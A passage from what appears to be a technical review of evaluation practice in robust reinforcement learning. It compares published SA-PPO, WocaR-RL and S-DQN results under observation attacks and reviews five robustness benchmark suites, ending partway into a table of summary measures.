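Two studies can state the same threat model, with the same norm and ε, and still report very different results for the same method. They may differ in how hard they search for damaging perturbations, which of their trained agents they report and how they summarize the test episodes. Published results for SA-PPO, which penalizes a policy for changing its action under perturbation, vary widely.

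### SA-PPO in three studies

The SA-PPO returns in Zhang et al. (2020) and Andam et al. (2026) agree well on Hopper but not on Walker2d. Zhang et al. (2021) report a third set of results at the same perturbation budgets.

| SA-PPO | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, clean | 3,704 | 3,705 | 3,555 |
| Hopper, Robust Sarsa | 1,236 | 1,130 | 1,363 |
| Hopper, lowest across attacks | 1,224 | 1,076 | 1,129 |
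| Walker2d, clean | 4,487 | 4,487 | 6,129 |
| Walker2d, Robust Sarsa | 2,168 | 3,808 | 803 |
| Walker2d, lowest across attacks | 2,076 | 2,908 | 401 |

The lowest returns on Hopper are within 14% of each other, but on Walker2d the largest of them is seven times the smallest. A new defense with an attacked return of 2,500 on Walker2d would look clearly better than SA-PPO when compared with the 2026 figure, but worse when compared with the 2021 figure.

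Several differences between the 2020 and 2026 studies could have contributed to the gap on Walker2d.

| Choice | 2020 | 2026 | Likely effect on the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa attackers | several, number not given | 432 | lower |
| Other learned attackers | none | 1,896 | lower |
| Agent reported | rule not stated | high clean return first, then best under attack | unclear |
| Statistic | mean of 50 episodes | interquartile mean of 1,000 episodes | lower on Walker2d |
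| Environment version | not stated | not stated | unknown |

### What 2,328 attackers found

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as learning rates, and a poor choice can make a strong attack look weak. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers for each method and task, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in the earlier work they mention. They describe each attacker as a separate configuration, but the ranges in their appendix give 776 configurations. That matches the total if they trained each configuration with three random seeds.

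The last column below counts how often each attack produced the lowest return for the study's 24 agents (eight methods on three tasks).

| Attack | Configurations | Attackers | CPU-hours per agent | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 | 13 times |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 | 8 times |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 | 3 times |

The total of about 33,168 CPU-hours excludes training the agents and the preliminary attacks used to choose among them.

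PA-AD used two thirds of the computing time but was rarely the most damaging attack, although earlier papers treat it as the strongest. Robust Sarsa, which is the oldest of the three attacks and needs the least computing time, was the most damaging for more than half of the agents. Many of the margins are tiny, but leaving out PA-AD would still have been a mistake, because it reduced the return of RaC-Mono, one of the study's new methods, to 1,603 on Walker2d, while the next strongest attack reduced it only to 2,667.

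Suppose an agent earns a return of 2,000 under most attackers, but each attacker has a 1% chance of finding a weakness that cuts the return to 400. A study that reports the lowest return it finds is more likely to report 400 if it tries more attackers.

| Attackers | Chance of finding the weakness | Average reported return |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 1,584 |
| 50 | 39% | 1,368 |
| 216 | 89% | 583 |
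| 2,328 | almost 100% | 400 |

The calculation assumes that the attackers succeed or fail independently. Attackers with similar settings tend to find the same weaknesses, so 2,328 of them amount to fewer than 2,328 independent attempts.

Picking the lowest of many results also introduces a bias. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong and the agent's returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 between episodes. If each attacker plays 50 episodes, the lowest average will typically be about 490 points below the true average by chance. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, as in the 2026 study, the bias falls to about 110 points. Running the selected attacker again on fresh episodes would remove this bias.

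### One setting of Robust Sarsa

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues directly tested how much a single attack setting matters by attacking the same agents using Robust Sarsa with and without its robustness term. This term keeps the learned action values from changing sharply when an action changes slightly.

| Agent | Without the robustness term | With the robustness term |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,757 | 779 |
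| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,015 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 2,225 | 914 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 3,701 | 2,168 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 716 | 1,036 |

The robustness term makes the Robust Sarsa attack much stronger on Hopper and Walker2d, but weaker against the undefended Humanoid agent. The main results list 884 as the lowest return for that Humanoid agent, although an attack in the appendix reduced it to 716. A search for strong attacks should therefore include settings that usually work badly. Andam and colleagues included versions of Robust Sarsa without the robustness term in theirs.

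### Rivals that faced different attacks

Attack effort can also differ between the rows of one table. Zhang and colleagues compare SA-DQN on Atari with a method by Fischer and colleagues, which trains a robust network to imitate a DQN. They tested SA-DQN with ten PGD steps but took the imitation results from Fischer and colleagues, who had used four. Zhang and colleagues disclose this difference and call the four-step attack weaker. The table shows the version of SA-DQN trained with PGD.

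| Game | Imitation, clean | Imitation, 4 steps | SA-DQN, clean | SA-DQN, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.7 | 18.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 239 | 191 | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| RoadRunner | 12,107 | 5,753 | 34,032 | 20,402 |

SA-DQN scored higher on three games despite facing the stronger attack, so the mismatch does not explain its lead there. On Freeway, the imitation agent scored higher but faced the weaker attack, so the order could change if both faced a ten-step attack. The lead on BankHeist comes mostly from a difference in clean scores, since both agents keep about 80% of theirs under attack.

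A PGD attack depends on its step size as well as its number of steps. Zhang and colleagues say that the step size is typically ε divided by the number of steps. With ten such steps, a pixel reaches the edge of the perturbation set only if every step moves it in the same direction, and if one step goes the other way, it ends at 0.8ε. Fifty steps of ε/50 are finer but reach no further, so a test that only adds steps in this way may miss perturbations that larger steps would find.

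The same attack is not always an equally hard test for every agent. Ordinary PGD ignores the smoothing noise in S-DQN, the method of Sun, Gao and Weng, when it computes the gradient. They adapted PGD to include the noise and compared both attacks on the same agents at ε = 0.05.

| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Adapted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
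| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The Freeway agent appears to keep 94% of its score under ordinary PGD, but it keeps only 19% under an attack adapted to its defense. Thousands of ordinary attackers could all miss the same weakness, so a large search can't replace adapting the attack. The same study found no significant difference between ordinary and adapted attacks on its PPO agents, so the need for adaptation has to be checked for each type of agent.

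### Which trained agent gets reported

Training the same method several times produces agents of very different quality. Papers usually report only one of these agents, and the method of choosing it varies between papers.

| Study | Training runs | Agent reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, PPO | at least 15, shown in a separate plot | rule not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, DDPG | 11 | median under the strongest attack |
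| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 21 | median robustness |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022, DQN | 10 random seeds | apparently an average over seeds |
| Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024, PPO | 15 | median |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | a sweep of settings, with three seeds | best under attack |

Suppose two invented methods each produce eight agents, with these attacked returns:

- **Method A:** 200, 400, 900, 1,000, 1,200, 1,700, 3,800 and 4,400
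- **Method B:** 1,200, 1,300, 1,400, 1,500, 1,500, 1,600, 1,700 and 1,800

The interquartile mean in the next table drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, here the middle four agents.

| Figure reported | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 4,400 | 1,800 | A |
| Mean | 1,700 | 1,500 | A |
| Interquartile mean | 1,200 | 1,500 | B |
| Median | 1,100 | 1,500 | B |

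Method A's figure ranges from 1,100 to 4,400 for the same agents. The best agent's result matters to a user who can train many agents, test them thoroughly and deploy one. The median matters more to someone who can train only one agent. It is also more stable, because the best result tends to rise with more runs while the median does not.

Andam and colleagues chose their agents in four steps:

1. Select agents with high clean returns from the sweep of training settings.
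2. Attack them with 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discard those that perform poorly.
3. Attack the remaining agents with the full set of attackers.
4. Report the agent with the best performance under attack.

The last step raises the reported figure, but the first may lower it. On Walker2d, an agent like the one from 2020, with a clean return of 4,487 and a lowest attacked return of 2,076, might be discarded at the first step if other agents earn 6,000. The remaining agents would then have high clean returns but might be vulnerable to attack. This could explain why SA-PPO's clean return is so high and its attacked return so low in the 2026 study, though the paper does not report the discarded agents.

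Choosing the best agent also favors methods with more settings to try. For each choice of learning rates, the appendix lists eight combinations of the other settings for SA-PPO and 16 for RaC-SA, which adjusts the weight of the SA-PPO penalty during training. RaC-SA has 48 combinations if we include the three tested values of η, the share of its clean return that the agent may lose under attack. If the attacked returns from different settings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500, the best of eight would average about 710 points above the mean and the best of 48 about 1,120. The method with the larger search would gain roughly 400 points even if it were no better.

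The published results show some evidence of this effect. In the main results, the Robust Sarsa returns for RaC-SA and RaC-Radial match those from the best of the three values of η on every task. On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA earns 4,802 with η at 50%, which puts it first of eight methods under Robust Sarsa. At 20%, the value that Andam and colleagues found most consistent across tasks, it earns 4,435 and would be fourth. Tuning η for each task is reasonable, because the older methods also had their penalty weights tuned, but the ranking then depends on how much tuning each method received.

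### Means and interquartile means

The 2026 study also applies the interquartile mean to the 1,000 test episodes of a single agent, which makes the result less sensitive to a few unusual episodes. But a walking robot under attack often either falls early and earns little, or stays up and earns thousands of points. If one of these outcomes occurs in fewer than a quarter of the episodes, the interquartile mean can leave it out completely.

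The two invented sets of returns below have almost the same interquartile mean and standard deviation as SA-PPO (803 ± 1,691) and RaC-SA (4,858 ± 1,823) under the Robust Sarsa attack on Walker2d.

| Invented returns | Interquartile mean | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in 80% of episodes, 5,030 in 20% | 800 | 1,692 | 1,646 |
| 300 in 20% of episodes, 4,860 in 80% | 4,860 | 1,824 | 3,948 |

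The interquartile mean excludes the first agent's successes and the second agent's falls, so it differs by 4,060 points between the agents, while their means differ by only about 2,300. The real returns may be distributed differently, but standard deviations this large show that many episodes ended far from the reported figure.

If SA-PPO's returns resembled the first row, its mean in 2026 would be about 1,650 instead of 803. The gap to the 2020 mean of 2,168 would shrink from about 1,370 points to about 520, so the choice of statistic alone could explain more than half of the original gap.

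The mean and the interquartile mean differ by at most one standard deviation. For SA-PPO under Robust Sarsa, this allows a difference of up to 1,691 points on Walker2d but only 265 on Hopper. This may partly explain why the 2020 and 2026 figures agree much better on Hopper than on Walker2d.

The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of episodes, which is hard to justify when the question is safety. A robot that falls in one episode out of five can have the same interquartile mean as one that never falls. The ordinary mean reflects the falls, but it does not show whether a low value comes from occasional severe failures or from consistently poor performance.

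### WocaR-RL without its regularizer

Two studies sometimes use the same name for different methods, so a difference between their results is not necessarily a failure to replicate. In the 2026 results, WocaR-RL performs very poorly under attack, with lowest returns of −89 on HalfCheetah, 596 on Hopper and 185 on Walker2d, whereas Liang and colleagues reported strong results on these tasks in the original paper.

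However, the original method minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = L_RL + κ_wst · L_wst + κ_reg · L_reg.

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second favors actions with a high estimated worst-case value. The third, the regularizer, is much like SA-PPO's but gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the difference between the highest and lowest action values.

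Andam and colleagues' row for WocaR-RL leaves out the third term. Their "WocaR-RL + SA" row adds an unweighted version of it, so it is closer to the original method. In this row, most of WocaR-RL's apparent failure disappears, along with most of the advantage of RaC-Mono, which they present as an improvement on WocaR-RL.

| Lowest return across attacks | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
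| WocaR-RL without the regularizer | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |
| Gain of RaC-Mono over the first row | +4,759 | +561 | +1,418 |
| Gain of RaC-Mono over the second row | +273 | +6 | −2,841 |

Andam and colleagues acknowledge that RaC-Mono has mixed results against WocaR-RL + SA, but their column of gains uses the version without the regularizer as the baseline. A reader who looks only at that column would think RaC-Mono is a large improvement on every task.

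The missing term does not explain the whole gap. When Liang and colleagues removed the regularizer from WocaR-RL on Hopper, the agent became less robust but still did better than those trained with ATLA. Even with an unweighted regularizer, the 2026 agent's lowest return on Hopper is 1,151, compared with the 2,390 that Liu and colleagues measured for WocaR-RL. The larger search for attacks, differences in training and the missing state weights could all contribute to the remaining gap.

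### Figures carried over from older tables

Copying a baseline's results from an earlier paper saves computing time, but it also carries over that paper's attack effort, choice of agent and statistic. Zhang and colleagues state that the imitation results in their 2020 table come from elsewhere. In other cases, matching numbers are the only sign that results may have been copied.

On BankHeist, Liang and colleagues report clean scores of 1308 ± 24 for a standard DQN and 1245 ± 14 for SA-DQN. The 2020 paper reports 1308.4 ± 24.1 and 1245.2 ± 14.5. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce both the means and the standard deviations, so the scores probably come from the older table or from the same released agents. Either is hard to reconcile with the newer table's caption, according to which each result comes from ten random seeds.

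The same table also lists identical results for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN under PGD on BankHeist, 1176 ± 63. Two different agents are very unlikely to produce this by chance, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

The SA-PPO results from 2021 are harder to interpret. The clean return on Walker2d matches the 2020 paper (4,487 ± 61 and 4,486.6 ± 60.7), which suggests that both papers tested the same agent. But the return under random noise, which requires no search, was 4,475 in 2020 and 4,867 in 2021. This difference of 392 points is too large to be chance, given 50 episodes and standard deviations below 50. The undefended Hopper agent also has the same clean return in both papers, but its return under noise fell from 2,915 to 2,101.

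In 2021, Zhang and colleagues may have reused the clean returns from the 2020 paper and attacked different agents, or they may have generated the noise differently. Reused returns would help explain why the Walker2d agent appears to score higher with noise than without it. But SA-PPO also scores higher with noise on Ant (4,986 points, compared with 4,292 without it), and the 2020 paper has no SA-PPO result for Ant to reuse.

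If both papers tested the same SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, its worst-case return is at most about 2,076, because an attack in the 2020 study had already reduced it to that level. The 2021 figure of 2,908 would then be more than 800 points too high, even though it came from a search with hundreds of attackers. The best ATLA agent's lead over SA-PPO would grow from 331 points to 1,163.

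## Benchmark suites and what each one fixes

A benchmark suite is a shared software package with ready-made tasks, perturbations and evaluation procedures. It is meant to get every group to run the same published test, which would remove many of the differences between papers. Researchers have released at least six suites for robust reinforcement learning since 2020. Some contain a finished test, but others contain parts from which each user builds a test, so two papers can use the same suite and still measure different things.

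### Fixed ranges for mass, friction and force

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the oldest of the six, the Real-World RL suite, in 2020. Chen and colleagues divide a task into four parts (observations, actions, dynamics and rewards), and according to their comparison, the suite covers disturbances to three of them, as well as delays and several disturbances at once. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not evaluate any robust training methods on it, so they provided no scores to compare new defenses with. The suite received little attention in the papers on the next two suites. The RRLS paper does not discuss it among related benchmarks, and in 2025 Gu and colleagues described RRLS as the only existing benchmark designed specifically for evaluating robustness.

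RRLS, released in June 2024, covers less but comes with a ready-made test. Its six MuJoCo tasks are Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Inverted Pendulum and Humanoid Standup. Zouitine and colleagues supply 17 uncertainty sets that give ranges for physical parameters and six that limit the forces an adversary may apply.

A function in the suite generates the grid of test environments for each set of ranges. With ten values per parameter, a three-parameter set gives 1,000 environments. Each set of physical ranges has a default grid, so papers that use the same default grid test their agents in the same conditions. Any weakness the grid misses goes undetected in all of those tests. Users still choose the training algorithm, its settings and the number of training runs.

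A shared test removes differences in conditions but not the variation between training runs. Zouitine and colleagues trained each of their five methods for five million steps with ten random seeds, but some differences between methods are still far from certain. On Humanoid Standup, M2TD3 had a worst-case score of 1.0 ± 3.32 and domain randomization had 0.04 ± 4.1. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs, the difference of 0.96 has a standard error of about 1.7. Reducing that error to half the difference would take about 120 runs of each method.

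The suite's normalized scores are also hard to compare across papers. They set ordinary TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1, so they depend on how well both reference methods trained. If TD3 earns 500, M2TD3 earns 1,500 and a new method earns 1,200, the new method scores 0.7. If another group's M2TD3 agents earn only 1,000, the same return of 1,200 scores 1.4. The original paper also lists raw returns, which avoid this problem.

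### Parts for building a test

Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, has over sixty tasks in eleven groups. They range from the usual MuJoCo robots to a robot arm in a kitchen, tasks with safety limits and tasks for several cooperating agents. To build a test, the user takes these steps:

1. Choose a task.
2. Choose what to disturb: the observations and rewards, the actions, or the environment.
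3. Choose a mode, which can be random noise, an adversary, a change to the robot or a change to its surroundings.
4. Choose when the disturbance acts.

The suite standardizes the software for these steps, but the user sets the size and timing of the disturbance. The paper's examples of suitable noise include Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 and uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither type corresponds to the usual ε. Gaussian noise has no maximum, and at a standard deviation of 0.1, at least one of HalfCheetah's 17 readings is off by more than 0.2 in 55% of time steps. The uniform noise is always positive, so it shifts every reading upward by 0.5 on average.

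Users also choose when the disturbance acts. Applying it during both training and testing measures how well a method learns to cope with a known disturbance. Applying it only during testing measures how a trained agent copes with a new one. PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell as the noise grew in both cases, but especially fast when the agent had trained without it.

The MuJoCo tasks are available in versions 2 to 5, and the paper's experiments mix them. For example, the test of attack frequency uses Ant-v4, while the test of changed gravity and wind uses Ant-v5. Four versions, two procedures, the three noise settings above and two attack intervals give at least 48 different tests that a paper could describe as "Ant with noisy observations in Robust-Gymnasium".

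Gu and colleagues test different methods on different tasks, so their experiments do not produce a single ranking. The most direct comparison of robust methods covers RSC, ATLA and DBC on two robot-arm tasks. In one, the distance to a door and the height of its handle change together. RSC was the most stable of the three, but its developers designed it for this kind of misleading correlation, and two of them, Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi, also worked on the suite. ATLA is meant for false observations, and here it had trained against errors of only 0.01. Gu and colleagues warn that researchers often test robust policies in settings "over-fitted to the proposed algorithms", and their own comparison has some of the same weakness.

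The suite's modular design has made it easy to extend. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework for simulated robot hands that play the piano. It has 912 task settings, 216 of them for robustness, and can disturb observations, actions, rewards, gravity, the friction between fingertips and keys, and the starting position of the hands. The paper sets standard levels for these disturbances, but users can change their size and frequency or combine several.

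Xu and colleagues found that altered actions and starting positions lowered a PPO agent's reward the most, while gravity and friction generally mattered less. On a three-hand version of *Für Elise*, the reward fell further as they added more types of noise. They also compared five algorithms under noisy actions and rewards. SAC, a standard algorithm, did better than SCPO, a robust method designed for changed dynamics.

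These results come from agents that play imperfectly even without disturbances. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if an agent presses every required key and no others. Without disturbances, the agents scored 0.63 on *Clair de Lune* and 0.42 on *Für Elise*, the two pieces used to test robustness. The score of an agent that already misses many notes has less room to fall, so better agents might respond differently.

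OmniPiano appeared in November 2026, too recently for others to have used it. It uses Robust-Gymnasium, but this is weak evidence that Robust-Gymnasium is widely adopted, because Shangding Gu is an author of both suites. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a 2024 survey revised in 2025 or later, describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but young, and less widely adopted than general robustness libraries.

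### One ε and two norms

RoAd-RL, which Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, concentrates on attacks on observations. Every test has the same sequence:

observation → attack → defense → policy → action

The defenses here try to repair the observation just before it reaches the policy, for example by averaging the last three observations or replacing suspicious readings with earlier ones. They do not change how the agent trains.

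The published benchmark covers six agents, with DQN, PPO and SAC each applied to LunarLander (a spacecraft landing task) and a highway driving task. Each agent faces four attack conditions (none, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential readings) and eight defense conditions (none and seven defenses), for 192 configurations. Each configuration runs at ε = 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with 3 seeds and 40 episodes per seed. The paper's results table contains only 126 configurations because it omits the unattacked runs and one defense.

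RoAd-RL specifies its test of observation attacks more precisely than any other suite, but the same budget allows different perturbations for different agents. It uses an ℓ∞ limit for policies with discrete actions, such as DQN, and an ℓ2 limit for policies with continuous actions, such as SAC. At ε = 0.05, an adversary attacking DQN can shift all eight LunarLander readings by 0.05 each. Against SAC, it can shift one reading by 0.05 or all eight by about 0.018 each.

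| Task | Inputs | Greatest ℓ2 length, discrete actions | Greatest ℓ2 length, continuous actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Highway | 25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |

The ℓ∞ set contains the ℓ2 set, so we at least know that the ℓ∞ test is harder. On LunarLander, DQN lost at most 21% of its clean score, averaged over the range of ε, while SAC lost 41% under PGD. DQN's lead is more convincing because it faced the harder ℓ∞ test. If SAC had done better, the result would have been difficult to interpret because its test was easier.

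The fixed attacks are fairly weak. Against the LunarLander DQN, FGSM did more damage with one step than PGD did with ten. The step size may explain this. Each PGD step is a tenth of ε, so PGD can stop short of the edge of the perturbation set, while FGSM moves every reading to the edge in one step. Mohan and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that one gradient step is enough.

The order of the sequence also prevents an attack in RoAd-RL from adapting to the defense, because the attack receives the observation and the policy but not the defense. It may therefore miss weaknesses that an adapted attack would find, as ordinary PGD missed those of the smoothed Freeway agent of Sun, Gao and Weng.

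The benchmark also contains no adversarially trained agents and no learned attackers, so it cannot show how SA-PPO, ATLA and RADIAL agents compare, or how any agent fares against Robust Sarsa, SA-RL or PA-AD. Mohan and colleagues plan to add adversarial training.

Their clearest finding is that a defense can do more harm than the attack. On the highway task, the undefended SAC agent's score did not fall under attack, but adding a detector of suspicious observations reduced it by more than 80%. With the same detector, the LunarLander DQN performed almost equally badly under all three attacks, so the detector must have caused most of the damage. The abstract's claim that averaging recent observations "consistently achieves strong performance" holds for SAC on LunarLander, but on the highway task the same defense cut SAC's score almost in half.

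Two of the six agents provide little information about robustness. The LunarLander PPO agent performed so poorly that attacks often raised its score, as Mohan and colleagues acknowledge. The highway PPO agent had the same score, to three decimal places, in all 21 combinations of attack and defense, perhaps because it takes the same action whatever it observes.

### Seven fields for describing a disturbance

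RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, has the most complete notation for a disturbance. It uses seven fields, shown here for a test in which the Hopper robot is pushed repeatedly.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | where the disturbance enters | dynamics |
| Factor | what it changes | force on the torso |
| Mode | how the software constructs it | non-stationary |
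| Magnitude | how large it is | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | when random values change | new random direction for each push |
| Schedule | how it varies over time | 12 steps out of every 250 |
| Seed | starting point for the random numbers | any fixed number |

With this description, another group can repeat the pushes exactly. The description is less complete for attacks on observations because it has no field for the norm, the units or the number of optimization steps. Two groups could write down the same MAD attack with ε = 0.05 and run very different numbers of steps. It also has no field for the environment version, although the paper names the version for most tasks.

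The library contains 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones. Two papers that use the library's ATLA run the same code, which removes one source of disagreement. The benchmark has 273 disturbance settings, of which 220 are for the main comparison, 44 are for separate tests of each source, and 9 include combinations. Chen and colleagues trained each method in the main comparison with five seeds. Their score has fixed reference points, unlike the one in RRLS. A Hopper return of −20 always counts as 0 and a return of 3,234 as 100, so a new paper can use the same scale without retraining any reference agents.

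### What the lead of the robust methods measures

The robust methods' lead over the standard ones shrinks from 10.3 to 5.1 points as the disturbances grow. This lead mostly reflects how well the methods handle changes in physics. On the MuJoCo tasks, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

Of the 220 settings in the main comparison, 212 change the dynamics, 8 change actions and none change observations. The comparison therefore provides little information about observation attacks, the threat model ATLA was designed for, and it cannot confirm or contradict results from tables of such attacks.

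The lead also depends on which methods are in each group. Some learn online, by acting in the environment, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. Six of the 14 robust methods in the comparison learn online, but only two of the six standard ones do. If online agents averaged 80 points, offline agents averaged 50, and robust training had no effect, the robust group would still lead by 2.9 points when each method has equal weight.

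Chen and colleagues provide a better measure by also comparing robust methods with the standard algorithm they extend, where one exists.

| Type of robust method | Gain over all standard methods | Gain over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning objective | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, changed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changed learning objective | 2.9 | 3.8 |
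| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generated future states | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The figures in the second column are more modest. The 95% intervals for the last two rows include zero, so these methods may owe most of their lead to a strong base algorithm. Even the 5.5 in the first row may be too high. Two of the three methods it is based on are ATLA variants, which trained for about 5 million steps, while the PPO agents used for comparison trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too.

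### A method's target and its strengths

Chen and colleagues also conclude that the disturbance a method claims to address does not reliably predict where it performs best. The evidence comes mainly from the 44 settings that test each source of disturbance separately. This total counts the same 22 Hopper settings twice, once for the online methods and once for the offline methods.

The two leading online methods won on their own targets, domain randomization on dynamics and ATLA-SA on observations. They also won on delayed and altered actions, which none of the library's methods target. The evidence against relying on targets therefore comes from other methods with the same targets, which did less well, and from the offline methods, where the leader changed from one source to another. In the main comparison, though, methods that model changed dynamics were the strongest under changed dynamics.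 A method's target seems to be a useful first clue to its performance, but it is of little help in choosing between two methods that share it.

The observation tests are also milder than those in most papers on observation attacks. They use three types of noise and the MAD attack at ε = 0.02 and 0.05, below the 0.075 at which the Hopper ATLA agents trained. The MAD attack software requires a network without memory, but ATLA-SA agents have a recurrent network that uses the last 100 steps. The description of the attack does not explain how to apply it to a recurrent agent, so part of ATLA-SA's lead on the observation tests could come from a weaker attack.

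Other results show how much a test of only one source can miss. In a Hopper test based on settings for a real humanoid robot, delaying actions by one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced the score by about two thirds. Of the other suites, only the Real-World RL suite had evaluated delays. When Chen and colleagues combined all the disturbances in a test, the strongest online and offline methods both scored less than half as much as normal.

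A method can also score high while behaving unsafely. In a test where a robot arm opens a drawer under changed conditions, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded 99.6% of the time. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint strain limit in 84% of episodes, and DR-PPO in none.

### The choices each suite fixes

Chen and colleagues compare the suites by the number of methods and types of disturbance they cover, and RobustRLlib ranks first. But to compare two published results, a reader needs to know which choices each suite leaves to the researchers who use it. The table covers the five suites released since 2024.

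| Choice | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | RoAd-RL | RobustRLlib | OmniPiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | fixed ranges | user decides | five values of ε | fixed levels | standard levels, adjustable |
| Units | physical units | depend on the disturbance | those of the environment's observations | multiples of normal for most physics tests; unclear for MAD | depend on the disturbance |
| Norm | none; a range per parameter | depends on the chosen noise or attack | ℓ∞ or ℓ2, depending on the actions | ℓ∞ for attacks on observations | none; noise and constant shifts |
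| Frequency | constant within an episode in the static test | user decides | every step | recorded for each disturbance | user decides |
| Version | not named; Ant's 27 inputs match v4 | v2 to v5, user decides | named for each test | named for most tasks; v5 for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d | its own piano environment |
| Attack effort | default grid | user decides | FGSM, ten-step PGD, JSMA | MAD, number of steps not given | no search in the published tests |

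The last row is the weakest because none of these suites has a standard test with learned attackers, a fixed number of configurations and a fixed observation budget. A defense could do well in all five and still fail against an attacker trained to defeat it, just as ATLA failed against PA-AD on Ant. For attacks on observations, the inherited budgets and the search by Andam and colleagues are still closer to a common standard than any suite.

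### Tuning to a public test

A fixed test encourages researchers to tune their methods to it, and the suites already contain examples. In RRLS, domain randomization trains on parameters drawn from the same ranges that the test covers, while ordinary TD3 trains only on the normal robot. In RobustRLlib, domain randomization trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest test on the MuJoCo tasks sets the same three factors to 0.9 and 1.1, the ends of that training range.

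Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to show. Robust training often assumes that the designer knows the range of conditions in advance, and a fair test of such a method uses that range. This shows that the method can cover a known range, not that it can handle conditions outside it. RobustRLlib tests these two abilities separately on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Some agents train with friction between 0.2 and 1.1 and link masses between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal, and are then tested with a friction of 0.1 and masses of 1.5 times normal.

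Researchers can also tune to the random numbers. RoAd-RL calculates the seed of each test episode from the experiment's seed and the episode number, using

episode seed = (10,007 × experiment seed + episode number) mod 2³¹.

The final test uses three experiment seeds with 40 episodes each, so everyone can know all 120 episodes in advance. This makes results easy to reproduce, but a group that trains many agents could pick one that happens to do well on those episodes. Repeating the test with other seeds would expose this with little extra effort. The published grid of physical parameters has the same weakness, which a tester could check for by adding values between the grid points.

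Without a public test, researchers usually design their own to evaluate a new method, which gives them even more room to favor it. With a suite, all groups can tune to the same target, and outsiders can check the result under slightly different conditions. The risk of tuning is therefore a good reason to hold back some seeds and parameter values, but not to go back to private tests.

### Several suites instead of one

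The more serious objection is that rival suites recreate the problem they were meant to solve. Zouitine and colleagues introduced RRLS in 2024 because the field had no standard set of benchmarks. Gu and colleagues gave much the same reason for their suite a year later. In 2026, Mohan and colleagues wrote that adversarial reinforcement learning "lacks a widely adopted benchmarking framework", without mentioning either suite. Three of the suites alter the dynamics of Hopper, but they change different things by different amounts.

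| Suite | Change to Hopper | Multiple of the normal value |
|---|---|---|
| RRLS | friction | 0.1 to 3 |
| RRLS | torso mass | 0.03 to 0.85 |
| RRLS | thigh mass | 0.03 to 1.02 |
| Robust-Gymnasium | torso length | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Robust-Gymnasium | foot length | 0.74 to 1.26 |
| RobustRLlib, main comparison | gravity, body shape, motor strength | 0.6 to 1.4 |

A method's score on one of these tests is a very poor guide to its score on another. The suites also emphasize different statistics. RRLS reports both the lowest and the average return, and domain randomization ranks first only on the average. RobustRLlib reports averages, and domain randomization scores highest among the online methods it tests on changed dynamics. M2TD3, which had the best worst-case results in RRLS, is not included in RobustRLlib. Authors can now choose the suite that suits their method, much as they could previously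 choose ε.

Still, the suites improve on what came before, because a few well-documented tests are easier to compare than dozens of private ones with missing details. This benefit depends on authors keeping the default settings or listing every change, which matters most for Robust-Gymnasium because its users choose so many of the settings themselves. The suites also partly serve different purposes, since RRLS tests changed physics and RoAd-RL tests false observations, and no single score could cover both.

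None of the five papers since 2024 reports testing the same trained agents on another suite. Testing even a handful of agents on more than one suite would show whether the suites rank them in a similar order. If they did, a result from one suite would also be evidence of how agents compare on the others, and the number of suites would matter much less.

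## Reporting rules and summary measures

Two papers can report results from the same test on the same agents and still seem to disagree, because one gives the return at a single perturbation budget and the other gives the average return over several. Readers also need enough detail about the test to interpret the reported number.

The table uses C for an agent's clean return and U(ε) for its attacked return at budget ε.

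| Summary | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
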